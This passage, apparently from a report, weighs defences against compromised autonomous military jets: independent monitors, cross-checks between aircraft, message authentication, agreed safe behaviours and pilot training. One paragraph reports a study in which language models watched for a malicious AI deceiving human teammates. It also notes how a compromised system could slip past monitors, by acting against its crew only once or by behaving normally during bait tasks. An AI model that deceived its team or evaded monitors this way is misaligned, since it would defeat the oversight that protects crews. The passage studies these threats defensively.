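| Independent monitor | Little until it gives a warning, then an urgent decision | About 21 false warnings for each real one at the rates above |
| Cross-checks between aircraft | Little if automatic, until two aircraft disagree | More as the number of aircraft grows |
| Authentication of messages | Almost none | Rejects some genuine messages, which then look like missing reports |
| Agreed safe behaviours | Remembering what the jet will do | Each false trigger takes a healthy jet off its task |
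| Training | Time on the ground and more checking in the air | More healthy jets under suspicion |

A monitor should keep working when the jet's main computer is compromised. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a sentinel designed for simulated surveillance drones, which would run on a separate computer from the ordinary ground control system. The sentinel would estimate the likelihood of an attack and suggest ways to recover, such as reloading the original route, steering the drone manually or calling in a replacement. For some options it would also predict how well the drone would work afterwards and how long recovery would take, with a margin of error.

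A separate computer makes the sentinel harder to compromise, but the sentinel would still base its estimate on the drone's telemetry. If that telemetry were false, both the sentinel and the operator could be wrong. Using the predictions also requires the operator to trade quality against time, which a drone operator may manage but a pilot evading a missile probably can't.

Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that name the system that may be affected and give a degree of certainty. In the example, such a warning would show a 4.5 per cent chance of an attack instead of simply announcing one. The pilot would know where to look and would have less reason to feel misled if the jet had not been compromised. However, designers would need a realistic estimate of how common attacks are, which may not be available early in a war.

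Monitors can also look at behaviour instead of telemetry. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) used language models to watch a 25-round trivia game in which a malicious AI worked with three people. The results suggest that the models could recognise patterns of deception from the players' actions alone. But one of the study's approaches combined classifications from several rounds, and a jet that acted against its crew only once would leave no such pattern. *DASH* (2025) proposes "bait tasks" meant to expose a compromised vehicle or AI before it does serious harm. A bait task in the air would use some of the jet's time, and an adversary who recognised it could have the jet behave normally during it.

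Cross-checks between aircraft give crews evidence from outside the suspect jet, but they produce more false alarms as a formation grows. Four jets form six pairs. If each pair independently has a 1 per cent chance of disagreeing by accident during a sortie, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. With only two jets, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that the jets are sound if they all run the same software, because an adversary may have altered every copy.

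Authentication lets a receiver verify who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it on the way. The software can do this without involving the pilot, so authentication adds the least workload of these defences. It protects well against altered orders, but it can't show that the content of a message is true. If an adversary has compromised the jet itself or misled its sensors, the jet will send a false track with valid authentication. A display that marked the track as "verified" might then make the pilot trust the false track more.

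An agreed safe behaviour doesn't require anyone to diagnose the problem. On one approach in the Oxford-led experiment, false guidance led pilots towards the far end of the runway. Twenty-six of the 30 abandoned the landing, and the other four continued because they had a good view of the runway. Abandoning the landing is a standard response to an approach that looks wrong, whatever the cause. An uncrewed jet could similarly lock its weapons and fly to an agreed point whenever its orders conflicted or another aircraft disputed its position.

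This would take very little of the pilot's attention, but it would interrupt the mission. If the trigger were as sensitive as the warning system in the example, 1 in 50 sorties by a healthy jet would end at the agreed point. Locking the weapons without sending the jet there would keep its sensors in use and might be a better first step. The behaviour also has to run on a part of the jet that the adversary hasn't altered, and an adversary who learned the agreed point could wait there.

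Training could at least lead pilots to consider an attack as a possible explanation. Kim and colleagues concluded that operators without dedicated preparation can't respond to a detected attack in time or reliably choose how to recover. Alshammari's thesis *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security* (2019), which drew on interviews and an experiment, also called for training and made recommendations for the Royal Saudi Air Force. Because nobody can rehearse every possible attack, Gontar and colleagues suggest teaching pilots how attacks can affect an aircraft and giving them unexpected events in the simulator.

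The sentinel researchers later recruited pilots at the Air Force Institute of Technology to choose recovery options after simulated attacks on drones. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that such simulations could teach people to stay appropriately suspicious even when there has been no alert. Gay and colleagues' officers did worst in that situation.

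Training could also make pilots too suspicious. A pilot who queried a jet after every unexpected manoeuvre would have less time for the fight, and most of those manoeuvres would be harmless. Researchers could measure the effects of training by having trained and untrained pilots fly many missions, most of them uneventful, with a few faults and very few attacks. They would have to count the healthy jets each group sent home as well as the attacks it missed.
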